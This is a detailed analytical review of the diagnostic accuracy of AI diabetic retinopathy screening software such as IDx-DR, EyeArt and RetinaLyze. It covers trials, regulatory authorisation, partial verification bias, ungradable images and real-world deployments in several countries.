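The readers did not know the software's results, so those results could not influence their grades. The protocol called for reference photographs of everyone, whatever the software found. This avoided partial verification and made it possible to count the cases the software missed.

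The headline figures are based on the stereo photographs alone. OCT can show oedema that photographs don't, so Abràmoff and colleagues also ran an analysis that counted oedema seen on OCT at the centre of the macula as disease. In that analysis, sensitivity was 85.9% and specificity was unchanged.

### The results and the missed cases

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed both sets of photographs. The reading centre could not supply a complete grade for 40 of them, and the software gave no result for another 33. The table covers the remaining 819.

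| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Of the 25 people the software missed, 24 had mild disease at ETDRS level 35, which is normally below the English referral threshold, so an English programme would not count most of these misses as errors. The other person had clinically significant macular oedema. The software flagged everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative disease.

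The software missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula, the kind that doctors now treat with injections. It found all 16 people with proliferative disease, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 79%.

The trial did not compare the software with doctors examining the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease. Those studies involved different patients, so they are weak evidence that the software is better than an ophthalmologist.

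The 73 people left out of the table differed from those analysed. Nearly half had a cloudy lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the people left out and 28% of those analysed. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance when the two percentages are compared directly, although Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race. The accuracy figures are therefore least informative about older patients with cataracts, and possibly about Black patients.

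### What the regulator authorised

IDx applied to the FDA on 12 January 2018 and received authorisation three months later. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, health care providers may use the software to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. The authorisation covers one camera, the Topcon NW400. The decision created a new legal category, the "retinal diagnostic software device", which remains in the federal regulations on eCFR, the US government's online code.

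The FDA requires all manufacturers in this device category to test the software under the expected conditions of use, measure how much results vary between operators and cameras, and train the people who take the photographs. They must also specify in advance how large a change to the device could affect its safety or effectiveness. IDx's plan stated when such a change would require a new submission. A later version, described in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, produced a result for 95.2% of final submissions, compared with 96.4% for version 2.0, which the FDA authorised first.

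To test repeatability, staff photographed 24 of the trial's participants ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs produced the same result, and for the other participant, nine out of ten sets did. A patient's result therefore depends very little on who takes the pictures.

The FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the risks. It considered false negatives the main danger, but thought them manageable because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case, and because patients are still advised to see an eye care professional every year. The second reason is weak for the patients the software is supposed to help. Abràmoff and colleagues justify screening in primary care by pointing out that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

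The first reason is stronger, but the repeatability result weakens it. If the software misses a faint lesion this year, it will probably miss the same lesion next year unless the disease has advanced. Repeat screening helps mainly because the software is much better at finding advanced disease. The trial measured accuracy using photographs taken at a single visit for each patient, so it could not show how many people would come to harm between screenings.

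### The same accuracy where disease is rarer

In the trial, 173 of the 238 positive results were correct, a positive predictive value of 73%. This figure could be lower in a clinic where fewer patients have the disease. The table applies the published sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at different rates of disease.

| Share with disease | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
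|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (all trial participants analysed) | 209 | 31 | 71 | 75% | 95.7% |
| 19% (trial participants without enrichment) | 169 | 25 | 75 | 69% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 | 51% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 88 | 33% | 99.3% |

At 5% prevalence, two out of three people sent to a specialist would not have the disease. A clinic may move to lower rows of this table over time, because the first round of screening finds disease that has built up over years and later rounds find mainly new cases.

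The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same, which is doubtful. Where disease is rarer, it may also be milder, and nearly all the cases that IDx-DR missed were at the mildest level that counted as a case. Specificity can also vary between populations, for reasons that only testing in them can uncover.

The positive predictive value of another program, RetinaLyze, differed widely between Danish studies. It was 73.6% in a hospital setting, where retinopathy is more common, and 31.1% in general practice, according to *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026). The studies differed in other ways too, but the general practice researchers had expected a low figure because so few of their patients had the disease.

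### Patients without a result

The IDx-DR trial's main figures exclude the 33 people for whom the software gave no result. Unusually, the published details allow a reader to recalculate the figures with these people included, because the reading centre had graded all 33 from its own photographs and found disease in ten.

| How the 33 people are counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 173 of 198 = 87.4% | 556 of 621 = 89.5% |
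| As positive | 183 of 208 = 88.0% | 556 of 644 = 86.3% |
| As negative | 173 of 208 = 83.2% | 579 of 644 = 89.9% |

These are simple counts, so the first row differs slightly from the published figures, which come from a statistical model. In one passage, the FDA summary gives the number of people without a result as 38, still including ten with disease. Using that number would change the specificities by less than one percentage point.

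Counting these people as positive fits the authorised use best, because the FDA's instructions are to retest or refer anyone without a result. Sensitivity then rises slightly, but 23 more people without disease are referred. Counting people without a result as negative would fit a clinic that doesn't follow up failed photographs. Ten people with disease would go home unexamined, and sensitivity would fall by four percentage points.

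Nobody knows whether the 40 people without a complete reading-centre grade had the disease, so Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about every one of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a confidence interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. The whole interval is still above the 75% that the trial set out to exclude, but it is now below 85%. The FDA summary gives the same results but describes the assumption differently, as 35 people who all had disease. The 80.7% figure is best taken as a rough lower limit.

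All these adjustments are small because only 4% of patients had no result, but keeping that number low took considerable effort. About a third of participants needed at least one repeat attempt, and 24% needed eye drops before the software produced a result. A clinic that used the same software without drops could expect no result for roughly a quarter of its patients.

### Recent studies in Denmark and Australia

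Two later studies tested other programs in everyday clinics, without routine eye drops. Krogh and colleagues worked with ten general practices in northern Denmark. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at five Australian sites. According to AOP's *Using AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy in Australia* (2025), the sites were two general practices, two endocrinology clinics and an Aboriginal medical centre.

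| | IDx-DR trial | Danish study | Australian trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 22 and over, with diabetes and no known retinopathy | Aged 18–70, with type 2 diabetes | Aged 18 and over with diabetes, or anyone aged 50 and over |
| Number | 892 completed, 819 analysed | 220 screened, 183 returned for the reference examination | 863 enrolled |
| Photographs of each eye | Two | One | One |
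| Reference standard | Majority of three readers, wide stereo photographs | Two ophthalmologists, separate photographs taken with drops | Human grading |
| Disease to be found | ETDRS level 35 or above, or macular oedema | Any retinopathy | Referable retinopathy |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 73.7% (51.2–88.2%) | 83.7% (78.2–88.3%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 90.2% (86.5–93.0%) | 96.1% (94.7–97.2%) |
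| Too poor to use | 4% of people | 18.6% of images according to experts, none according to the software | 13.4% of images according to the software, 15.6% according to human graders |

It is unwise to rank the three programs by sensitivity because, as the rows on disease and reference standard show, the studies differed in both. The Danish software had to find even the mildest retinopathy, but the IDx-DR trial counted patients with retinopathy that mild as healthy.

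The Danish estimate is also very imprecise. Only 19 of the 336 images analysed showed retinopathy, and the software found 14 of them, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by five percentage points. Three of the five images it missed showed moderate disease, for which many programmes refer patients. Krogh and colleagues, who call the study an early-stage evaluation, did not calculate a sample size and let each practice recruit whoever it could within a month.

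They also excluded the roughly 5% of images on which the two ophthalmologists disagreed about whether there was any retinopathy. That is nearly as large a share as the 5.7% of analysed images in which both found disease. Krogh and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the disputed images may have made the software look better than it is.

RetinaLyze is supposed to give a grey result when a photograph's quality is too poor. The most worrying finding is that it never did so, although two experts judged 68 images ungradable. Some staff had relied on the software to check quality. The camera showed each new picture for only two seconds, and staff had to reopen the picture to look longer.

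RetinaLyze counts red spots, and a blurred photograph may show none. The published tables fit this explanation. The analysis included 62 poor images, and the software classified 58 of them as healthy. It gave a false alarm on only two of the 58 without disease, a much lower rate than on the good images, and missed two of the four with disease. If the practices had referred all 62 instead, sensitivity would have been 84% rather than 74%, but specificity would have dropped from 90% to 73%. Krogh and colleagues also tried leaving the poor images out, which gave a sensitivity of 80.0% and a specificity of 89.0%. These figures apply to a clinic that always notices a poor image and manages to replace it.

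In the reference examination, the ophthalmologist noted something other than retinopathy in 96 of the 183 patients, including 16 with cataract, five with glaucoma and many more with less specific signs around the optic nerve. The software was not designed to detect these, so a patient who takes a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy could be seriously mistaken. The FDA required IDx to warn users about this, specifically mentioning glaucoma.

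The Australian trial was larger and was publicly funded by the Medical Research Future Fund, according to the Centre for Eye Research Australia's *AI scans accurately detect diabetic eye disease in Australian trial*. AOP reported that the software was 93% accurate. The published figures imply that about 23% of the cases analysed had referable retinopathy, so a program that referred nobody would have been about 77% accurate. Sensitivity is more useful to a clinic than accuracy. It was 83.7%, meaning that the software missed about one in six cases of referable retinopathy.

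The Australian system's higher specificity would be valuable where disease is rare. At 5% prevalence, its positive predictive value would be 53%, compared with 33% for IDx-DR. But the Australian clinics also referred patients whose images were ungradable, and 13.4% of images were. If the same percentage of patients had ungradable images, 134 of every 1,000 people screened would need a referral because of poor photographs and only about 68 because the software had found signs of disease. Better photographs would then reduce the specialists' workload more than a better classifier would.

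An earlier Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Scheetz, Koca and colleagues, 2021), reported a sensitivity of 96.9%, but its main analysis excluded 33 of 236 participants because their images were missing or ungradable. Most of the 33 had small pupils or cataracts, so the sensitivity figure leaves out patients whom any clinic that screens people with diabetes will encounter.

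### What the checklists ask

Researchers have drawn up checklists to make such problems easier to spot. One of them, STARD-AI, covers what a published study should disclose. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* after consulting more than 240 people. It has 18 items that are new or modified from the general STARD guideline of 2015.

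Several of the 40 items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* apply directly to retinal screening. Authors should state the software version, who labelled the data, and whether they set the threshold in advance. They should explain how they handled unclear results and missing data, and report the severity of the disease and the full table of right and wrong answers. They must list excluded people separately from excluded data, so that readers can tell if a study enrolled everybody but then discarded poor photographs. Other items cover commercial interests and whether the software's outputs are stored for later checking.

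A fully reported study can still be biased. Krogh and colleagues followed the 2015 guideline, so readers can see that the study excluded disputed images and can recalculate its results. Reviewers use the QUADAS tools to judge how much such choices matter. They check whether enrolment was consecutive or random, whether each test was read without knowledge of the other's result, whether everyone received the same reference standard, and whether everyone was included in the analysis.

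The latest version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. This suits the Danish study, whose two estimates deserve different judgements. One includes all the images and reflects what happened in the practices, while the other depends on experts removing photographs that the software had accepted. For an English reviewer, the ideal trial would use the English referral threshold, so the IDx-DR result could be at low risk of bias and still not apply to the reviewer's question. Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues set out plans for a version specific to AI in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*.

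*Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues, 2025) tested EyeArt on 247 eyes of 128 people in Oslo, Norway. One author worked for EyeArt's manufacturer. The study excluded ungradable eyes by design. EyeArt gives no result for either eye if one photograph is ungradable, so the team uploaded the good eye's pictures twice to get a result. In ordinary use, those patients would have had no result.

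Karabeg and colleagues report a sensitivity of 89.7% for referable disease, with a confidence interval of 85.9% to 93.4%. An interval that narrow would require about 247 eyes with referable disease, but only about 29 of the 247 eyes in the study had it. The software found 26 of those 29, which gives an interval of roughly 74% to 96%.

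## Checking accuracy in other populations

The measured accuracy of IDx-DR varies considerably from place to place. The 2026 external review for the UK National Screening Committee covers two later studies that can be compared with the manufacturer's 2018 trial. One took place at a specialised diabetes centre in Germany and the other in primary care clinics around San Francisco.

| | American trial, 2018 | Germany | San Francisco area |
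|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 819 | 1,145 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 83.0% | 60.3% |

Much of the drop in specificity in the Californian study probably comes from who was included in the analysis. Of the 1,222 people in the study, 1,042 never had the in-person examination that served as the reference standard, and most of those had a negative result from the software. The calculation therefore left out most of the software's correct negatives, and included only 35 of them and 23 false positives.

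The German study shows a real change in performance. Staff there didn't use eye drops, and the software could not analyse the photographs of 438 of 1,618 patients (27%). In the American trial, staff used drops if the first attempts failed, and the software could not analyse the photographs of 4% of patients.

### Why the figures move

A system's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of disease grades among patients, even when its detection rate for each grade stays the same. In the London study by Rudnicka and colleagues, the MONA system detected 79.9% of cases with background retinopathy and maculopathy (R1M1), 98.4% of pre-proliferative cases and 96.8% of proliferative cases. Its overall sensitivity was 84.2% because R1M1 made up 76% of the referable cases. In a clinic where R1M1 made up half the referable cases and the two more severe grades a quarter each, the same detection rates would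 give an overall sensitivity of 88.8%.

The software's results depend partly on the photographs, and programmes differ in how many they take and how they use pupil-dilating drops. Macdonald and colleagues add that cameras, image processing and file formats can also alter performance, so they give more weight to studies from programmes similar to the English one.

A different referral threshold can change the software's measured accuracy even if its output stays the same. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a result as positive if a system reported any retinopathy or couldn't read the photographs, then compared it with the English threshold for referral. EyeArt had a false-positive rate of 39.8%, but about half of those false positives came from people with background retinopathy below that threshold. Among people with no retinopathy, the rate was 26.4%.

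Local grading habits have a similar effect. If graders in one clinic ignore a single doubtful red dot and graders in another record it as disease, software that always reports the dot will have a lower specificity in the clinic that ignores it. Researchers can check whether grading explains a gap between two clinics by having one panel regrade both sets of photographs, then scoring the software's original answers against the new grades. If the gap disappears, the local graders caused it, but a gap that remains is more likely to come from the patients or the photographs.

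### Seven systems on American veterans' photographs

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans who attended screening in Atlanta or Seattle between 2006 and 2018. The versions tested are now more than six years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

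The veterans' health service refers anyone who has any retinopathy or whose photographs are unreadable. The systems had sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificities from 60.4% to 83.7% when scored against the service's routine grades.

Atlanta staff used pupil-dilating drops for every patient, trained their photographers extensively and retook poor pictures. Seattle staff did not routinely use drops. Graders could not read the photographs from 2.5% of visits in Atlanta and 16.2% in Seattle. Negative results were also correct more often in Atlanta (90.7% to 98.1%) than in Seattle (77.6% to 90.7%). Drops probably explain part of the difference, but the patients differed too. About half of those in Atlanta were African American, compared with 12% in Seattle.

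Positive results seemed more reliable in Seattle, where predictive values ranged from 42.0% to 62.9%, than in Atlanta, where they ranged from 24.8% to 39.1%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to more retinopathy in Seattle (30.0% against 14.8%), but those percentages include unreadable photographs. Without them, graders recorded retinopathy at 13.7% of visits in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta. Much of Seattle's advantage probably came from the unreadable photographs, since flagging one counted as a correct positive.

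The researchers also had specialists regrade 735 visits without seeing the original grades. A retina specialist settled disagreements without knowing who had given which grade. Against this stricter standard, the service's own graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only one system was statistically indistinguishable from them on both measures. Two others reached a sensitivity of 92.7% but gave more false alarms. That sensitivity is well above the best result against the routine grades, but the researchers had deliberately included extra cases of severe disease in the 735 visits, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better grading.

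The service's graders found every readable case of moderate or worse retinopathy in this sample. One system missed 25.6% of the proliferative cases (11 of 43, inferred from the published statistics). Lee and colleagues had promised the companies anonymity, so clinics could not tell which system to avoid.

### Eight systems in London

Rudnicka and colleagues named the products in their published results. They used 202,886 consecutive screening visits to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022, of which 201,438 had complete grades. None of the systems had been trained on these photographs. The researchers ran the software on their own server, and the companies had no access to the human grades. The table shows the share of visits each system flagged, broken down by final human grade.

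| | No retinopathy | All referable | R1M1 | Pre-proliferative (R2) | Proliferative (R3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 61.4% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| EyeArt | 26.4% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 50.6% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 89.8% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
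| MONA | 4.3% | 84.2% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% |

Some of these differences are trade-offs between missed disease and false alarms, where a buyer could reasonably prefer either system, but others are not. EyeArt found almost as much referable disease as NEC while flagging fewer than half as many people without retinopathy. DRISTi flagged about three times as many people without retinopathy as OphtAI did but found less referable disease overall, although it did better on proliferative cases.

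Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems detected pre-proliferative and proliferative disease at least as well as the first human graders, who called 95.4% of the pre-proliferative cases and 95.8% of the proliferative cases referable. This comparison favors the software, because a case counted as detected if a system reported any disease or could not read the photographs. If the graders' detections also include any report of retinopathy, which is enough to send the photographs to a second grader, their rates rise to 99.4% and 98.4%. Only NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup matched these rates on pre-proliferative disease, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi on proliferative disease.

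Few of the missed cases were urgent. Among 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed 5 to 24 visits that led to an urgent referral to an ophthalmologist.

### Ethnicity and age

The London patients were 32% White, 17% Black and 39% South Asian, and the study was large enough to examine each group separately. For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, a system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. The gaps were larger for R1M1, and they affected the figures for all referable disease.

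| | Sensitivity, White patients | Sensitivity, Black patients | False positives, White patients | False positives, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 32.5% | 23.6% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 10.0% | 16.3% |

For each of these systems, sensitivity and false positives moved in the same direction. DRISTi flagged fewer Black patients whether or not they had referable disease, and EyeArt flagged more. Each system behaved as if it had a different operating point for each group, even though its threshold was the same for everyone. Retinal pigment, which varies between ethnic groups, might explain this, but the study didn't test the cause. The false positives also include people with background retinopathy, so part of the difference may reflect how common that is in each group.

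EyeArt's extra positives among Black patients would give human graders more work, whereas DRISTi's extra negatives would mean more missed maculopathy. Rudnicka and colleagues report no systematic bias by ethnicity. That is fair for the more severe grades, but a gap of seven percentage points would still matter to a programme with many Black patients.

MONA's sensitivity fell with age, from 90.2% in people under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 and over, while its false-positive rate rose from 14.4% to 16.9%. A shift in the operating point can't explain this, because it would have moved both figures in the same direction. Older people more often have cataracts and small pupils, which make photographs harder for human graders to read too. Over eight years in two London programmes, the graders who read photographs first recognised 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable in people under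 30, but only 91.7% in people aged 75 and over.

### The English pathway and the cases nobody rechecks

The London results depend on final grades from the English pathway, which has three levels of grading. A primary grader sees every set of photographs. If this grader finds background or pre-proliferative retinopathy, or maculopathy, a secondary grader looks at the photographs without knowing the first grade. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader with access to both grades makes the final decision. Photographs that are unreadable or appear to show proliferative disease go straight to a referral outcome grader, who also confirms the other referrals.

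When the primary grader finds no retinopathy or maculopathy, only a random 10% of these clear results go to a secondary grader, and the other 90% become final.

Suppose 10,000 people have referable disease and the primary grader calls 400 of them clear. Later graders recheck 40 of those 400 and correct all 40. The other 360 enter the reference standard as healthy. Now suppose software finds all 400 cases the primary grader missed and 9,300 of the 9,600 the primary grader found.

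| | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Primary grader | 9,600 / 10,000 = 96% | 9,600 / 9,640 = 99.6% |
| Software | 9,700 / 10,000 = 97% | 9,340 / 9,640 = 96.9% |

The software is slightly better than the grader but appears clearly worse. In addition, 360 of its correct detections are counted as false positives because nobody rechecked them. This has little effect on its measured specificity, because London had about seven visits without referable disease for every one with it. Among 70,000 visits without referable disease, 360 false positives would lower specificity by about half a percentage point. The lack of rechecking mainly distorts the comparison with the grader.

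The London study also had partial verification, but the effect differed from that in the Californian study. In the Californian study, most people whom the software had cleared were left out of the analysis. The London study kept such people in and treated the primary grader's unchecked grade as correct. For this reason, the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers rated the London reference standard as biased towards the primary grader, and Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge the bias.

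The size of this effect in London is unknown, but the published figures suggest an upper limit for pre-proliferative disease. Primary graders had failed to report any retinopathy in about 23 of the 3,881 cases in the final grades. If the random recheck had caught all 23, roughly 207 others would have gone unnoticed, and the graders' true detection rate would be about 94% instead of 99.4%. The 94% figure is probably too low, because the graders may have called some of the 23 ungradable, in which case a colleague would have looked at them anyway, and because poor eyesight also prompts further checks.

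Rudnicka and colleagues offer some reassurance by comparing North East London with South East London. Primary graders recognised 96.3% of active proliferative cases as referable in North East London and 96.7% in South East London, and the researchers think their graders are unlikely to have missed proliferative disease. But both programmes follow the national rule of rechecking 10% of clear results, so the comparison shows that the two groups of graders perform alike without ruling out cases that neither programme recorded.

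### Four systems in Tanzania

In August 2026, Charles Cleland and colleagues published a comparison of four systems on 2,068 photographs from 689 people at a regional screening programme in Kilimanjaro. Graders from the English programme supplied the reference standard, and a senior grader settled their disagreements. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) summarises the results.

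The study counted 379 people as having referable disease. This number apparently includes people whose photographs the graders couldn't read, since the published percentages are consistent with 379 of all 689 people being counted as referable and the other 310 as not referable. Three of the four systems had also run in London. The London sensitivities below also count ungradable photographs as referable, so they are lower than those in the earlier table.

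| | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, London | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
| SELENA+ | not tested | 91.8% | not tested | 72.9% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.8% |
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 74.5% | 79.0% |

Of the three systems tested in both London and Tanzania, OphtAI had the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity in London, but the lowest sensitivity and highest specificity in Tanzania. A Tanzanian health service that relied on the London ranking would have misjudged all three systems.

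Disease was more advanced in Tanzania, where 93 of the 379 people had proliferative retinopathy, and this may explain part of the rise in sensitivity for Remidio and MONA. It doesn't explain why OphtAI's sensitivity barely changed, or why specificity moved in different directions. The software versions, thresholds and cameras may also have differed. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same versions at the same thresholds on both sets of photographs.

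In Tanzania, Remidio's system found 37 more of the 379 people who needed referral than OphtAI did, but raised 27 more false alarms. That seems a good trade-off, but more than half the people in this sample needed referral, and the trade-off would be worse where most people are healthy. The International Centre for Eye Health points out that the study was not designed to determine which system is better, and that a screening service might also care whether a system works offline, which Remidio's does as standard.

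Three systems found all 93 people with proliferative disease, and SELENA+ missed one. Finding 93 out of 93 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 96%.

When the researchers excluded photographs that the human graders had called ungradable, the systems' sensitivities rose from 83.9–93.7% to 91.2–96.6%. The systems had therefore given a negative result to some people whose photographs a trained grader could not read.

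The London data allow a rough estimate of this problem for each system. Human graders called the photographs from 5,622 visits ungradable. EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits and MONA about 36%. MONA may have read some of those photographs correctly, but nobody can tell from the photographs alone. Its low false-positive rate is less attractive if it also gives all-clear results to people whose retinas nobody could see properly.

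### The companies that did not take part

In all three studies, researchers tested a minority of the products they had identified. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies, and five took part. In London, eight of the 25 invited companies took part. Those that didn't included the makers of IDx-DR and SELENA+, Google, and the body behind Scotland's grading software. For the Tanzanian study, researchers identified 26 systems and tested four. Some of the others didn't meet the study's criteria, and other developers declined or never replied.

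Companies that expect a poor result have a reason not to enter an independent test, so the systems tested may be better than those on sale generally. Rudnicka and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the eight companies that volunteered may have developed their software on populations similar to London's. But a company that already has favourable results also takes a commercial risk by entering, so some good systems may be missing as well. The range of sensitivities in London, from 83.7% to 98.7%, therefore can't be generalised from these eight products to the whole market.

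Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the London study, argue in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* that researchers should admit only companies that agree to let them publish named results, and should publish the list of all the companies they invited. The London study did both. They accept that requiring named results may put some companies off. Anonymity didn't obviously raise participation, though, since 22% of the invited companies took part in the anonymous American study and 32% in the London one. Health services have more leverage than researchers because they can refuse to buy a product that has no independent, named results.

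### Checking the negatives and testing locally

Researchers can correct for partial verification without regrading every clear result. In the example of 10,000 referable cases, rechecking a random 10% of the clear results found 40 cases that the primary grader had missed. Each represents about ten, so the best estimate is 400 missed cases and a sensitivity of 96%. This is less precise than regrading every clear result, because the count of 40 is subject to chance. Anything from about 290 to 540 missed cases is plausible, which gives a sensitivity between 94.6% and 97.1%. Rechecking a larger share would narrow that range. The correction only works if the sample is random and the second grader doesn't know the first result.

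When software flags an eye that a human grader called clear, masked regrading can show which was right. The regraders also need to see a random sample of the eyes on which the software and the human grader agreed, to catch errors that both made. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that a programme introducing software could recheck more than 10% of its negatives, at least temporarily, and study the types of error as well as the number.

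Local testing can also show that a threshold needs to change. In the German study, the RetCAD system had a sensitivity of 70.4% and a specificity of 93.9% at the manufacturer's threshold. One lower threshold gave a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 82.7%, and another gave 93.6% and 69.1%. The researchers chose at least one of the lower thresholds using the study's own patients, so the clinic would need to confirm its accuracy in new patients.

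Macdonald and colleagues also describe "silent trials", in which software runs alongside the human graders but nobody acts on its results. This lets a programme test the software with its own cameras, patients and computer systems without risk to anyone, and it could repeat the test after a software update. But a silent trial has to be large to measure sensitivity for the most dangerous disease precisely. With London's case mix, 2,000 visits would include about 240 with referable disease, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about four percentage points. Only about 20 would show proliferative retinopathy, and software that found all 20 could still have a true sensitivity as low as 83%.

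## Running the software in clinics and auditing it

Once a clinic acts on the software's results, which it doesn't do in a silent trial, patients depend on the accuracy of the whole pathway, from the person taking the photograph to the last grader who can change the result. Macdonald and colleagues point out that most studies measure the software alone.

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening, 1,000 of them with referable disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 950 people with disease and 1,800 without. Human graders then check everyone it flagged and refer 95% of those with disease and 5% of those without. That is about 900 people with disease and 90 without, so the whole pathway has a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of 99%. The human check removes most of the false alarms, but it also loses some real cases, and it can't recover the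 50 people the software missed because the graders never see their photographs.

These figures don't account for the possibility that graders work differently once the software is in use. The 2026 external review for the UK National Screening Committee found no study that replaced only the first human grader with software and compared the final grades with those of a fully human pathway.

### Photographs from the field

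Poor photographs can make the software less accurate. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, field workers photographed 11,199 people house to house in 20 regions of India, using a handheld camera and without dilating their pupils. The developers had built the software on photographs that experts took through dilated pupils with table-top cameras. It correctly classified only 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease, and it gave a disease result for about 35% of the eyes whose photographs were ungradable. It may have labelled some of the referable eyes it misclassified as ungradable, and many programmes would refer those patients too.

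### Google in Thailand, 2018–2020

Google first tried its software in everyday care in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take ten weeks. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Some spent time retaking or editing rejected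 pictures. The software also ran on remote servers, so a slow connection held up the queue. One nurse said that patients had arrived by 6 a.m. and that the clinic screened only ten of them in its first two hours.

At first, patients were referred automatically if the software rejected their image. They had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long journey. Nurses resented this when they could see no disease in the image. The researchers then changed who was referred without changing the software. Under the new rule, described in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), an eye specialist would review ungradable images alongside the patient's records and decide whether the journey was necessary.

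The image-quality threshold works like a second operating point. A strict threshold reduces false all-clears on blurred photographs but sends many healthy people on unnecessary trips to a specialist. A lax one, as in the Danish practices where RetinaLyze accepted every photograph, avoids many of those trips but allows more false all-clears. The right setting depends partly on how far away the specialist is, which developers can't know when they train the software.

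The software did help some nurses. Beede told MIT Technology Review about one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Interviews and observation are good for finding problems like these, but they can't show how many patients were better or worse off overall.

A separate study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), measured accuracy in 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result during the visit, and regional retina specialists later read every image as a safety check. Three American retina specialists set the reference standard by adjudication. The table shows the results for vision-threatening disease, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema.

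| | Software | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0%) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7%) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7%) |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The software found a larger share of cases than the specialists did, with about the same rate of false alarms. The confidence intervals for sensitivity are about as wide as a sample of 200 people with the disease would give, so the comparison is less precise than readers would expect from a study of 7,651 patients. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study.

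The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for reasons that included retinopathy, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight. A hospital therefore could not have used the software's sensitivity and specificity alone to work out how many appointments it would need.

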